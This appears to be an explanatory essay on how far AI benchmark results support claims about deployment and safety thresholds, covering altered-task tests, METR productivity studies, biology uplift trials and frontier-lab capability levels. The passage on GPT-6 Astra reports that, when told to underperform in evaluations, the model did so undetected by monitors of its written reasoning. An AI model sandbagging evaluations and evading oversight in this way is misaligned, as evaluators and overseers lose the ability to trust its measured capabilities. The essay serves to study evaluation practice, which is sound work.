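Some early tests changed one rule of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models do tasks such as addition in base nine instead of base ten. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine it is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. The procedure is the same except that one carries at nine instead of ten. The models did much worse on the altered tasks, though often better than chance. Other tests changed only the details. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in new names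 and numbers. Scores fell when the numbers changed.

The models in both studies are now out of date, so their scores aren't evidence about current systems. Jo and Wilson's 2026 rewording test, in which accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, included somewhat newer models. Both studies' designs are still useful because they distinguish memorizing a solution from working it out. A model that has memorized the solution to a problem should do worse when the numbers change, while one that works out the answer should do about as well.

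An evaluator could test M in this way by renaming the files, functions and variables in the 200 bugs and updating the hidden tests to match. Apart from the names, the faults and correct repairs would stay the same. If M still solved about 146, recognising the original names couldn't explain its score, although M might still recognise a project by its structure.

### Changes that cancel out

Altering test items can change a model's results on individual items even when its average score stays about the same. When Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant context to test items, average scores barely changed, but results on single items changed about ten times as much.

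An average score can barely change even when scores on individual items change a lot. Suppose M repairs bug A on 90% of attempts and bug B on 50%, for an average of 70%. Then an evaluator adds an unrelated email conversation to both bug reports. M's success rate on A falls to 57%, perhaps because it starts working on a problem mentioned in the emails. Its success rate on B rises to 77%, perhaps because the longer report leads it to search more of the project before editing. The average falls only 3 points, to 67%, although the success rates on the two bugs changed by 33 and 27 points.

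The cancellation depends on equal numbers of both kinds of bug. In a firm where nine out of ten bugs are like A, the same emails would reduce M's success rate from 86% to 59%. Someone who had seen only the 3-point change in the benchmark average would expect almost no effect. Reynolds argues that evaluators should report results in enough detail to support the claims that others will base on them. Here, that means publishing the results for each item with and without the added text, so the firm can look at the items most like its own bugs.

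Some changes in results on single items are due to chance. If M has a 70% chance of repairing a bug on any attempt, two attempts at the same report will give different results 42% of the time. One run with the added text and one without it would therefore show many changed results even if the text had no effect. To measure the text's effect, evaluators need to run each version several times and compare the changes with those between repeated runs of the original.

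### What a failure on an altered task shows

Suppose an AI system's score on a bug-fixing benchmark falls from 73% to 45% after the evaluator renames everything in the code. The system may be unable to trace faults and may have been recalling published repairs. It may be able to trace faults, but only in certain kinds of code. Or the new names may have made the bugs harder for any programmer to fix. The evaluator needs further tests to distinguish between these explanations.

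The evaluator could first check whether the altered task is harder in itself. Meaningless names such as `f1` and `x7` remove information that programmers normally use, so developers new to the project would probably also be slower or less successful with them. New names that still describe what the functions do would keep that information while removing the familiar words. If M's score then returned to about 73%, the original drop would have come mainly from the harder task. Base-nine addition raises the same problem because people also find it harder than base-ten addition. Wu and colleagues therefore included simple questions to check that the models had understood the altered rule.

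If M's score stays low with sensible names, the evaluator can check which bugs it still repairs. Suppose it repairs nearly all the bugs that involve a single function and almost none that involve several files. Then M can trace faults, but the category "can repair software" is too broad for it. The description "can repair faults within one function" would fit both sets of results and give a prediction to test on new code. Demand ratings could help by showing that the remaining failures have high values on the same scale.

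If M rarely fixed renamed bugs of any kind, even easy ones, and showed signs of memorization, such as using the original names in its edits, that would be evidence that it can't trace faults. The evaluator should still try other prompts and tools before drawing that conclusion.

The original 146 repairs are still good evidence that M can repair bugs in familiar public projects with their names intact, and a user whose work consists of such bugs can rely on that evidence. But users with unfamiliar code should expect M's success rate to be closer to 45% than to 73%, unless the evaluator finds that the alteration itself made the bugs harder.

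## Do benchmark results carry over to deployment?

A firm that is considering M could draw a wrong conclusion from two correct results. M failed on only 27% of the bugs in the benchmark, and in a separate trial the firm's engineers caught 90% of an older model's faulty repairs. Multiplying the two failure rates suggests that fewer than 3% of M's repairs will be faulty when they reach the product. Reynolds devotes most of his July 2026 paper to combined inferences of this kind.

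### What has to match

Reynolds describes each end of an inference with five fields. The object is the system or workflow under test, the population is the rule that decides which cases count, and the conditions are the settings, tools and instructions. The outcome is what the evaluators record, and the period covers both the dates and the version of the system. The fields for M's benchmark result and for the firm's conclusion might look like this:

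| Field | Benchmark result | Firm's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Object | M in the publishers' harness | M, the firm's tools and the engineers who review the repairs |
| Population | 200 bugs from public Python projects | Bugs that the engineers choose to hand over |
| Conditions | One attempt, no feedback | Several attempts, with reviewers' comments |
| Outcome | The hidden tests pass | The repair enters the product and causes no fault |
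| Period | The week of the test | The next six months, including updates to M |

The two columns differ in every field, although "software repair" fairly describes both. Some differences may be harmless, but the firm needs evidence that they are. Reynolds calls such evidence a bridge. Saying that M belongs to the category "can repair software" doesn't provide it. A capability has no population, conditions or outcome of its own, so the firm would still have to find out how well systems with that capability do on its bugs.

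### Studies that never meet

In an example from Reynolds, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from an application that searches a legal database. These results don't show that the reviewed memos will nearly always be sound, because the benchmark involved no searching and the lawyers looked only for invented citations. If the application missed a controlling case, one that courts have to follow, on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos would have a serious defect even though both results were true.

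Reynolds calls this failure spurious adjacency, because the two studies only appear to be next to each other. Filling in the five fields usually reveals it, even to someone who knows no law. To repair the chain, the firm could make its own list of controlling cases for each request, have reviewers check every memo against the list, and count omissions as well as inventions.

### Studies that meet but mislead

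A chain can also fail when all five fields match. Suppose a law firm tests two systems, H and L, on the same 100 requests. H has the higher benchmark score and writes fewer defective drafts. Its defects are mostly omitted cases, while L's are mostly invented citations. The firm's reviewers catch every invented citation, because they can't find the cited case, but they catch only a quarter of the omissions.

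| Per 100 drafts | System H | System L |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that omit a case | 8 | 4 |
| Drafts that invent a citation | 2 | 26 |
| All defective drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Defects caught in review | 4 | 27 |
| Defects left, predicted from the pooled catch rate | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Defects actually left | 6 | 3 |

The reviewers catch 31 of the 40 defects, or 77.5%. If the firm applies this pooled rate to both systems, it expects H's final memos to have a third as many defects as L's, but they have twice as many. Checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the predicted and actual totals are both 9.

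The correct calculation for each system, assuming that review adds no new defects, is

P(final defect) = P(draft defect) × P(review misses it, given a draft defect from that system)

This gives 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 for H and 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 for L. The pooled calculation replaces both 0.60 and 0.10 with 0.225. That would be safe if reviewers were equally likely to catch a defect whichever system wrote the draft, a condition called conditional independence. The condition is false here, and Reynolds calls the result a transmission failure because the studies connect but their support doesn't carry over.

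The firm can correct its prediction if it has recorded the two kinds of defect separately. Reviewers miss three quarters of omissions, so 6 of H's 8 and 3 of L's 4 will remain. The firm could not calculate this from the totals, 10 and 30, alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that evaluators already produce a result for every item in each run, but usually discard these results after calculating a score. The paper's own archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Even a record of each defect's type would not be enough if reviewers caught a smaller share of H's omissions than of L's, perhaps because H writes more fluently.

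Reynolds accepts the objection that "defect" was too vague an outcome and that a more detailed description would have exposed a mismatch. Reynolds also accepts that the line between the two failures depends on how much detail the fields contain. But someone has to suspect that the type of defect matters before adding it to the description, and that requires knowing how lawyers review memos.

### When a local test makes the benchmark unnecessary

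People often say that they have "a benchmark plus local validation", which Reynolds says could mean three things. In composition, one study's conclusion is the starting point of the next. The firm considering M would have to test several models, show that those with higher benchmark scores write fewer faulty repairs for its own code, and then show how review affects those repairs. In convergence, separate studies support the same claim without building on one another. A benchmark, an expert's assessment and a training experiment might all suggest that M can trace faults, though their agreement would be weaker evidence if all three used the same projects.

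In replacement, the decision rests on direct evidence from the target, so the benchmark isn't needed. The firm could have M repair 200 bugs from the firm's own code, have its engineers review the repairs, and count how many go into the product without causing faults. A good result would support using M in that way, but it wouldn't show that the benchmark had predicted the result, because testing a single model can't show whether higher benchmark scores go with better repairs.

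Reynolds illustrates replacement with invented results for an Ontario law firm. The firm tests an AI assistant on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee is due. Review reduces defective memos from 38 to 1 for the clauses, but only from 52 to 18 for the notice periods. The firm tolerates a defect rate of up to 3%, so it can use the assistant with review for clauses but not for notice periods. Both kinds of request are "employment law", and an average over the two would have hidden the difference. Replacement requires a system and a workflow that the firm can run, so it doesn't help with a claim about a model that doesn't exist yet.

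### Did Kane already say this?

One could object that the warning about joined inferences is not new. Kane's account of validity already treats the use of a test score as a chain of inferences, each of which needs support, and Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link.

Reynolds agrees that Kane's account can include the assumptions connecting one inference to the next, and he doesn't claim to have found a gap in it. He replies that the remark about the weakest link assumes the inferences form a chain, which someone has to check first. A researcher who builds a whole argument may check this routinely. In AI, a developer often runs the benchmark, a product company adds search and filters, and a customer studies the review process, so none of them sees the whole chain. They can use the five fields to compare their findings.

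This reply is fair, but it means the contribution is more a procedure than a discovery, and procedures also need testing. Reynolds acknowledges that his examples are constructed and proposes comparing evaluators' decisions with and without the procedure. He also warns that an evaluator can narrow a failed claim until it passes.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have made the kind of inference Reynolds warns about. Their tools retrieve documents from a legal database, and a language model writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and other companies made similar claims. The companies based these claims on how the tools worked and published no evidence about the answers.

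*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 preregistered legal questions. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, as did refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
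| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The tools did better than GPT-4 without a database, but they were far from free of hallucinations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate in the last column, but a lawyer would find them quite different to use. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

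Much of the gap between the advertising and the results comes from measuring different outcomes. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case and attributed the case to him. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense, but the answer was false. The systems also made legal errors. For example, Westlaw's tool produced an answer saying that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

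The choice of questions explains less of the gap. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which might seem unfairly difficult, and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice. Still, the questions weren't a random sample of lawyers' work, so the percentages don't estimate error rates in a law office. No lawyers used the answers, so the study can't show how many errors would have reached a client. The products tested were from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards.

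### The same repairs under two standards

The legal study differed from the companies' evidence in several fields at once. METR (2026) changed mainly the outcome, comparing automated tests with maintainers' decisions on the same AI repairs, which five models had written for 95 issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each repair. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected human repairs, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests (standard error 2.7).

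Some of the rejected repairs were badly written or ignored a project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. METR also tried a looser standard, counting repairs that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. This reduced the gap from about 35 points to 24, before any adjustment for human repairs, so some of the rejected repairs needed more than minor changes.

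Both standards applied to the same repairs, so neither the user nor the choice of tasks can explain the gap. It exists because the tests leave out things that the models didn't produce without being asked. However, the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, on old issues whose original fixes they might have recognised.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the tests. In a small check, they would have accepted such a repair on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but it covered problems that a strong model had trouble solving. If more of the failed repairs were acceptable than the check suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

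### Novices in a laboratory

Language models have beaten experts on some biology benchmarks, which has led to concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to carry out tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

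Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. With so few completions, the trial was likely to detect a benefit only if it was very large, roughly a tripling of the completion rate.

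Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059), and the group with models finished about six days sooner. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to analyse all the tasks together, and estimated that the models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably give a modest benefit, though the data are also consistent with no benefit. The models date from mid-2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

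A benchmark score for the model alone would have predicted these results poorly, for several possible reasons. In the molecular cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, so people who used them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. The users may also have asked poor questions, although neither heavier use of the models nor previous experience with them clearly predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Some of the work also required manual skill, which the models could only describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

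*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology tasks, helps to separate these explanations. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. Novices with access often roughly matched or outperformed the models working alone. On a long virology exercise, however, novices with and without access had similar scores.

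So novices can get useful answers out of a model, at least when the answer is the whole task. This makes it less likely that poor use of the models explains most of the laboratory result, and more likely that the physical work and the need to get a long series of steps right mattered. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies didn't randomly assign the same people to computer tasks and laboratory tasks.

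### Developers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied sixteen developers completing 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR notes that the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

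The benchmark and the trial measure different things, so their results are compatible. A model that solves half of a set of issues on its own may slow down an expert who has to explain the task, read the result and correct it. The experts also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. But the trial didn't vary those features at random, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown each one caused.

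In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). On these figures alone, AI could have saved developers a lot of time, saved them almost none, or slowed them down slightly.

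METR considers the new data unreliable. Some developers wouldn't join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate is likely to be a lower bound on the benefit. Any claim about what AI adds compares work done with it to work done without it, and that comparison becomes harder to make as the tools improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

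### Asking users instead

Surveys avoid that problem by asking people to imagine working without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI can speed up a task by more than it increases the value of a person's work, because it changes which tasks people choose. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast on that task. But if the dashboard is unimportant and she wouldn't have built it without AI, the value of her work hardly changes. A model's success rate on a benchmark of dashboard-building tasks would predict her speedup much better than the change in value.

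The answers may also be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

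METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of actual use. It took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. Nobody did the tasks without AI to check the model's estimates.

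### Where scores did predict use

Benchmark scores can still be useful for choosing a model. METR explicitly denies that its merge study shows otherwise, and the study contains some evidence that they are useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 51. The number of repairs that maintainers would accept also rose substantially, so choosing the later model for its higher score would have been a good decision.

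Smaller differences in score were less informative. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 issues, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of acceptable repairs barely increased because most of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only three more than Claude 4 Opus and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61, about as many as these two models, but METR judged its code quality substantially worse. This resembles the example of systems H and L, because the likelihood that a passing repair is acceptable depends on which model wrote it.

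Five models from two developers, all run in one harness, are too few to show how large a score difference must be to matter in practice. But the pattern gives the firm considering M a reasonable starting point. If a rival model solved 95 of the 200 bugs and M solved 146, the firm can try M first. If the rival solved 150, the scores give almost no reason to prefer either, and the firm would learn more by having its engineers review both models' repairs to a few dozen of its own bugs.

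## What do safety thresholds assume about untested conditions?

A developer can't use trial and error to find out whether its next model would help someone make a biological weapon, so several developers place each model in a risk level before release and match the safeguards to that level. These levels are capability categories, but a score alone doesn't determine a model's level. The developer also has to judge what a skilled user could do with the model outside the test, perhaps with better tools and much more time.

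One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is explicitly counterfactual. A model has the capability, called CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and suggest that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details help specify the comparison, but no responsible evaluator would run it. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers significant help with existing kinds of weapon for people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came close to testing a claim of that kind, and its results were compatible with both a large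 benefit and none.

### From test results to a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and at Critical it requires such safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

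In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI compares some scores with what it calls indicative thresholds. The threshold on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. For three new biology tests at the Critical level, OpenAI chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A model's level remains a matter of judgement even when the model crosses a threshold.

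Anthropic's first safety policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy also mentioned a numerical margin, a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a model judged safe should stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Such a buffer is a forecast about models that nobody has trained, so it has all the difficulties of predicting a benchmark score from computation.

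Anthropic's current policy has no fixed tests. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control. This lets evaluators use new evidence, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its tests. As of 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework used early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold meant to be triggered before a model reached a critical capability level. This works if capabilities grow slowly enough between rounds of testing.

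### Why failures are weaker evidence

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but failures are evidence that it lacks the ability only if the evaluators came close to eliciting its best performance. To conclude that a model is below a safety threshold, evaluators must also have tested it on tasks that cover the likely routes to harm.

Small samples add to the problem. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and the model solved none of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges. If those seven were a random sample of similar challenges, Astra's true success rate could still be as high as 35% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/7)). If the model had failed all of a hundred challenges, the bound would fall to 3%. But an attacker with a 3% chance on each attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

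Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Astra scored 48% on the troubleshooting test, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. For the most sensitive biology, OpenAI reports results from a "helpful-only" version, without the usual refusals. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, this version tries more often. A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected by systems that monitor its written reasoning. This makes a low score harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that Astra held back in the capability tests.

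A model can score below a threshold because of a flaw in the test. In one biology evaluation that OpenAI has since retired, a model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't told this. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 30%, and Astra scored 0%. If credit required naming only the right protein, picking one at random would have scored about 20%, so ignorance of biology alone can't explain the zero. Astra may have been naming several proteins or none. OpenAI also found that some earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) had inferred from a label in the test software that there was one answer.

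Astra also scored below the indicative thresholds on four other biology tests for the Critical level. In one, it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells from different mammals, and its best composite score was 0.45, compared with a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI says this task is less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands in for. Failing it shows that a model can't design a dangerous virus only if any model that could design one could also make these predictions. That is plausible, but OpenAI describes several of these tests as measuring skills that would reduce trial and error, and a well-funded team could afford a lot of it.

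### Astra's move to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Although it had only a few days of preliminary evaluations and some expert assessments, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's agentic work for risky actions. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

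Astra's most impressive score, 100% on ExploitBench, was poor evidence of how well it can exploit unfamiliar flaws. In this benchmark, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from a later year, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found two flaws that V8's maintainers didn't know about.

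OpenAI then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra had web access, the source code, standard tools and up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

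These successes are much better evidence than the benchmark, but they don't directly establish the threshold's claim, which is about "many" hardened systems. OpenAI had to extrapolate from one browser and one kernel. That is reasonable because browsers and kernels are among the most heavily defended software, so a model that can break both can probably break other systems too.

Irregular's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The conditions differed, since Irregular's environments had no public internet access, and the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened". The successes OpenAI reports should count for more than the failures Irregular saw in judging whether Astra has the ability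 at all. But OpenAI is withholding the products' names and the methods while the maintainers repair the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet check much of this evidence.

The August announcement was about the limits of OpenAI's evidence and would have been true even if Astra had turned out to lack the ability, while the September announcement was about the model itself. Neither was about what an ordinary customer can do, because the released version refuses advanced cyberattack requests and has other software to block them. These safeguards are masks in the philosophers' sense, and the capability level describes the model without them.

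### Anthropic's judgement on new weapons

Anthropic bases its decisions about CB-2 mostly on its models' failures. Its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, also covers the closely related Mythos 5. In it, the company judged that its models had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

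The two statements are compatible because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. But the threshold had mentioned replacement for only about two weeks. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that significantly helps a team and can't replace a specialist seems closer to crossing the old threshold than the new one. "Not CB-2" may therefore have meant something different in April than in June, and someone comparing the two judgements could mistake a change of definition for a difference between the models.

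Anthropic came to the same conclusion about later models, including Claude Opus 5 and, in September, Claude Opus 5.5. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on another model, Mythos 5.1, shows that most of the case depended on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Mythos 5.1 failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. This is probably better evidence than a low benchmark score, because human testers can follow up interesting answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. But the conclusion holds only if a real team with millions of dollars and a strong motive would not have got much more out of the model than the testers did.

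Anthropic relied partly on comparison to assess a different risk, that of a model acting against its developer's wishes. It had rated this risk as very low for Fable 5. It gave Opus 5 the same rating because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This approach saves much testing if models differ mainly in general capability, but a model that is weaker overall can be stronger in the skill that matters. The rating used for comparison can also change. After disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic assessed this risk as low rather than very low for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

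### Two versions in one simulated network

A model can also cross a capability threshold from one checkpoint to the next while keeping the same name. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a long attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. Both versions would belong to a category defined as "can complete the attack", since one success is enough, but only the later one would belong if the category required success in at least half the runs.

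With ten runs of each version, the difference might be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in total, their results would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. A developer who tested only the first version and then released the second could easily report the wrong category, but so could a developer who tested the same version twice.

AISI says that its range lacks active defenders and the defensive tools that companies often have, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. The successes therefore show that Mythos Preview can attack a weakly defended network of this kind, but not whether it could attack one that defenders are monitoring.

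### Categories that need no test

The European Union's AI Act avoids some of these problems by basing its threshold on training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it.

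Developers can work out a model's training computation before training begins. Poor elicitation can't lower the figure, and neither can a model that fails tests on purpose. Claiming that a planned model will belong to a category defined by training computation is therefore much safer than claiming that it will pass a benchmark, but it is also much less informative about what the model can do. Models with similar training computation differ widely in their abilities, and a better harness can raise a model's performance without adding to its training computation, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

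The compute threshold is most useful for deciding which developers must look for risks, but it is a poor substitute for looking for them. The Act lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, the company's own process for assessing risks, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

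### A threshold for the pace of research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends on a comparison with a world in which AI contributes little to research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider it crossed if AI capabilities advance, or seem likely to advance, at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase.

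METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is very close to the threshold, and its interval includes values on both sides. METR's comparison also differs slightly from the threshold's, because the earlier period METR used isn't necessarily Anthropic's fastest without AI's help. A narrower interval wouldn't settle how fast research would have gone without AI, which the threshold depends on.

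According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training for the next model, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The delay was a precaution about a model that didn't exist yet. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training.

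### Should developers classify models as a precaution?

The main argument for precaution is that missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm than adding needless safeguards. Suppose that needless safeguards would do 1 unit of harm and a missed capability 100, and that the safeguards would prevent the larger harm. Then they are worth having whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 1%, so evaluators who waited until they were fairly sure would act much too late. Anthropic followed this reasoning in 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons.

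Better evidence may also never come. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate, and none had high external validity. They argue that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, so weak evidence may reflect a limit on research rather than the absence of the capability. They want more investment in evaluation, and they warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

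One objection to the standard "cannot rule out" is that almost any advanced model could meet it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If every new model goes into the highest level by default, the level no longer helps anyone decide which models need the most attention. Anthropic responded by writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

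Safeguards also hinder people with good intentions. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and have similar capabilities, and it counts more against pausing alone than against adding safeguards.

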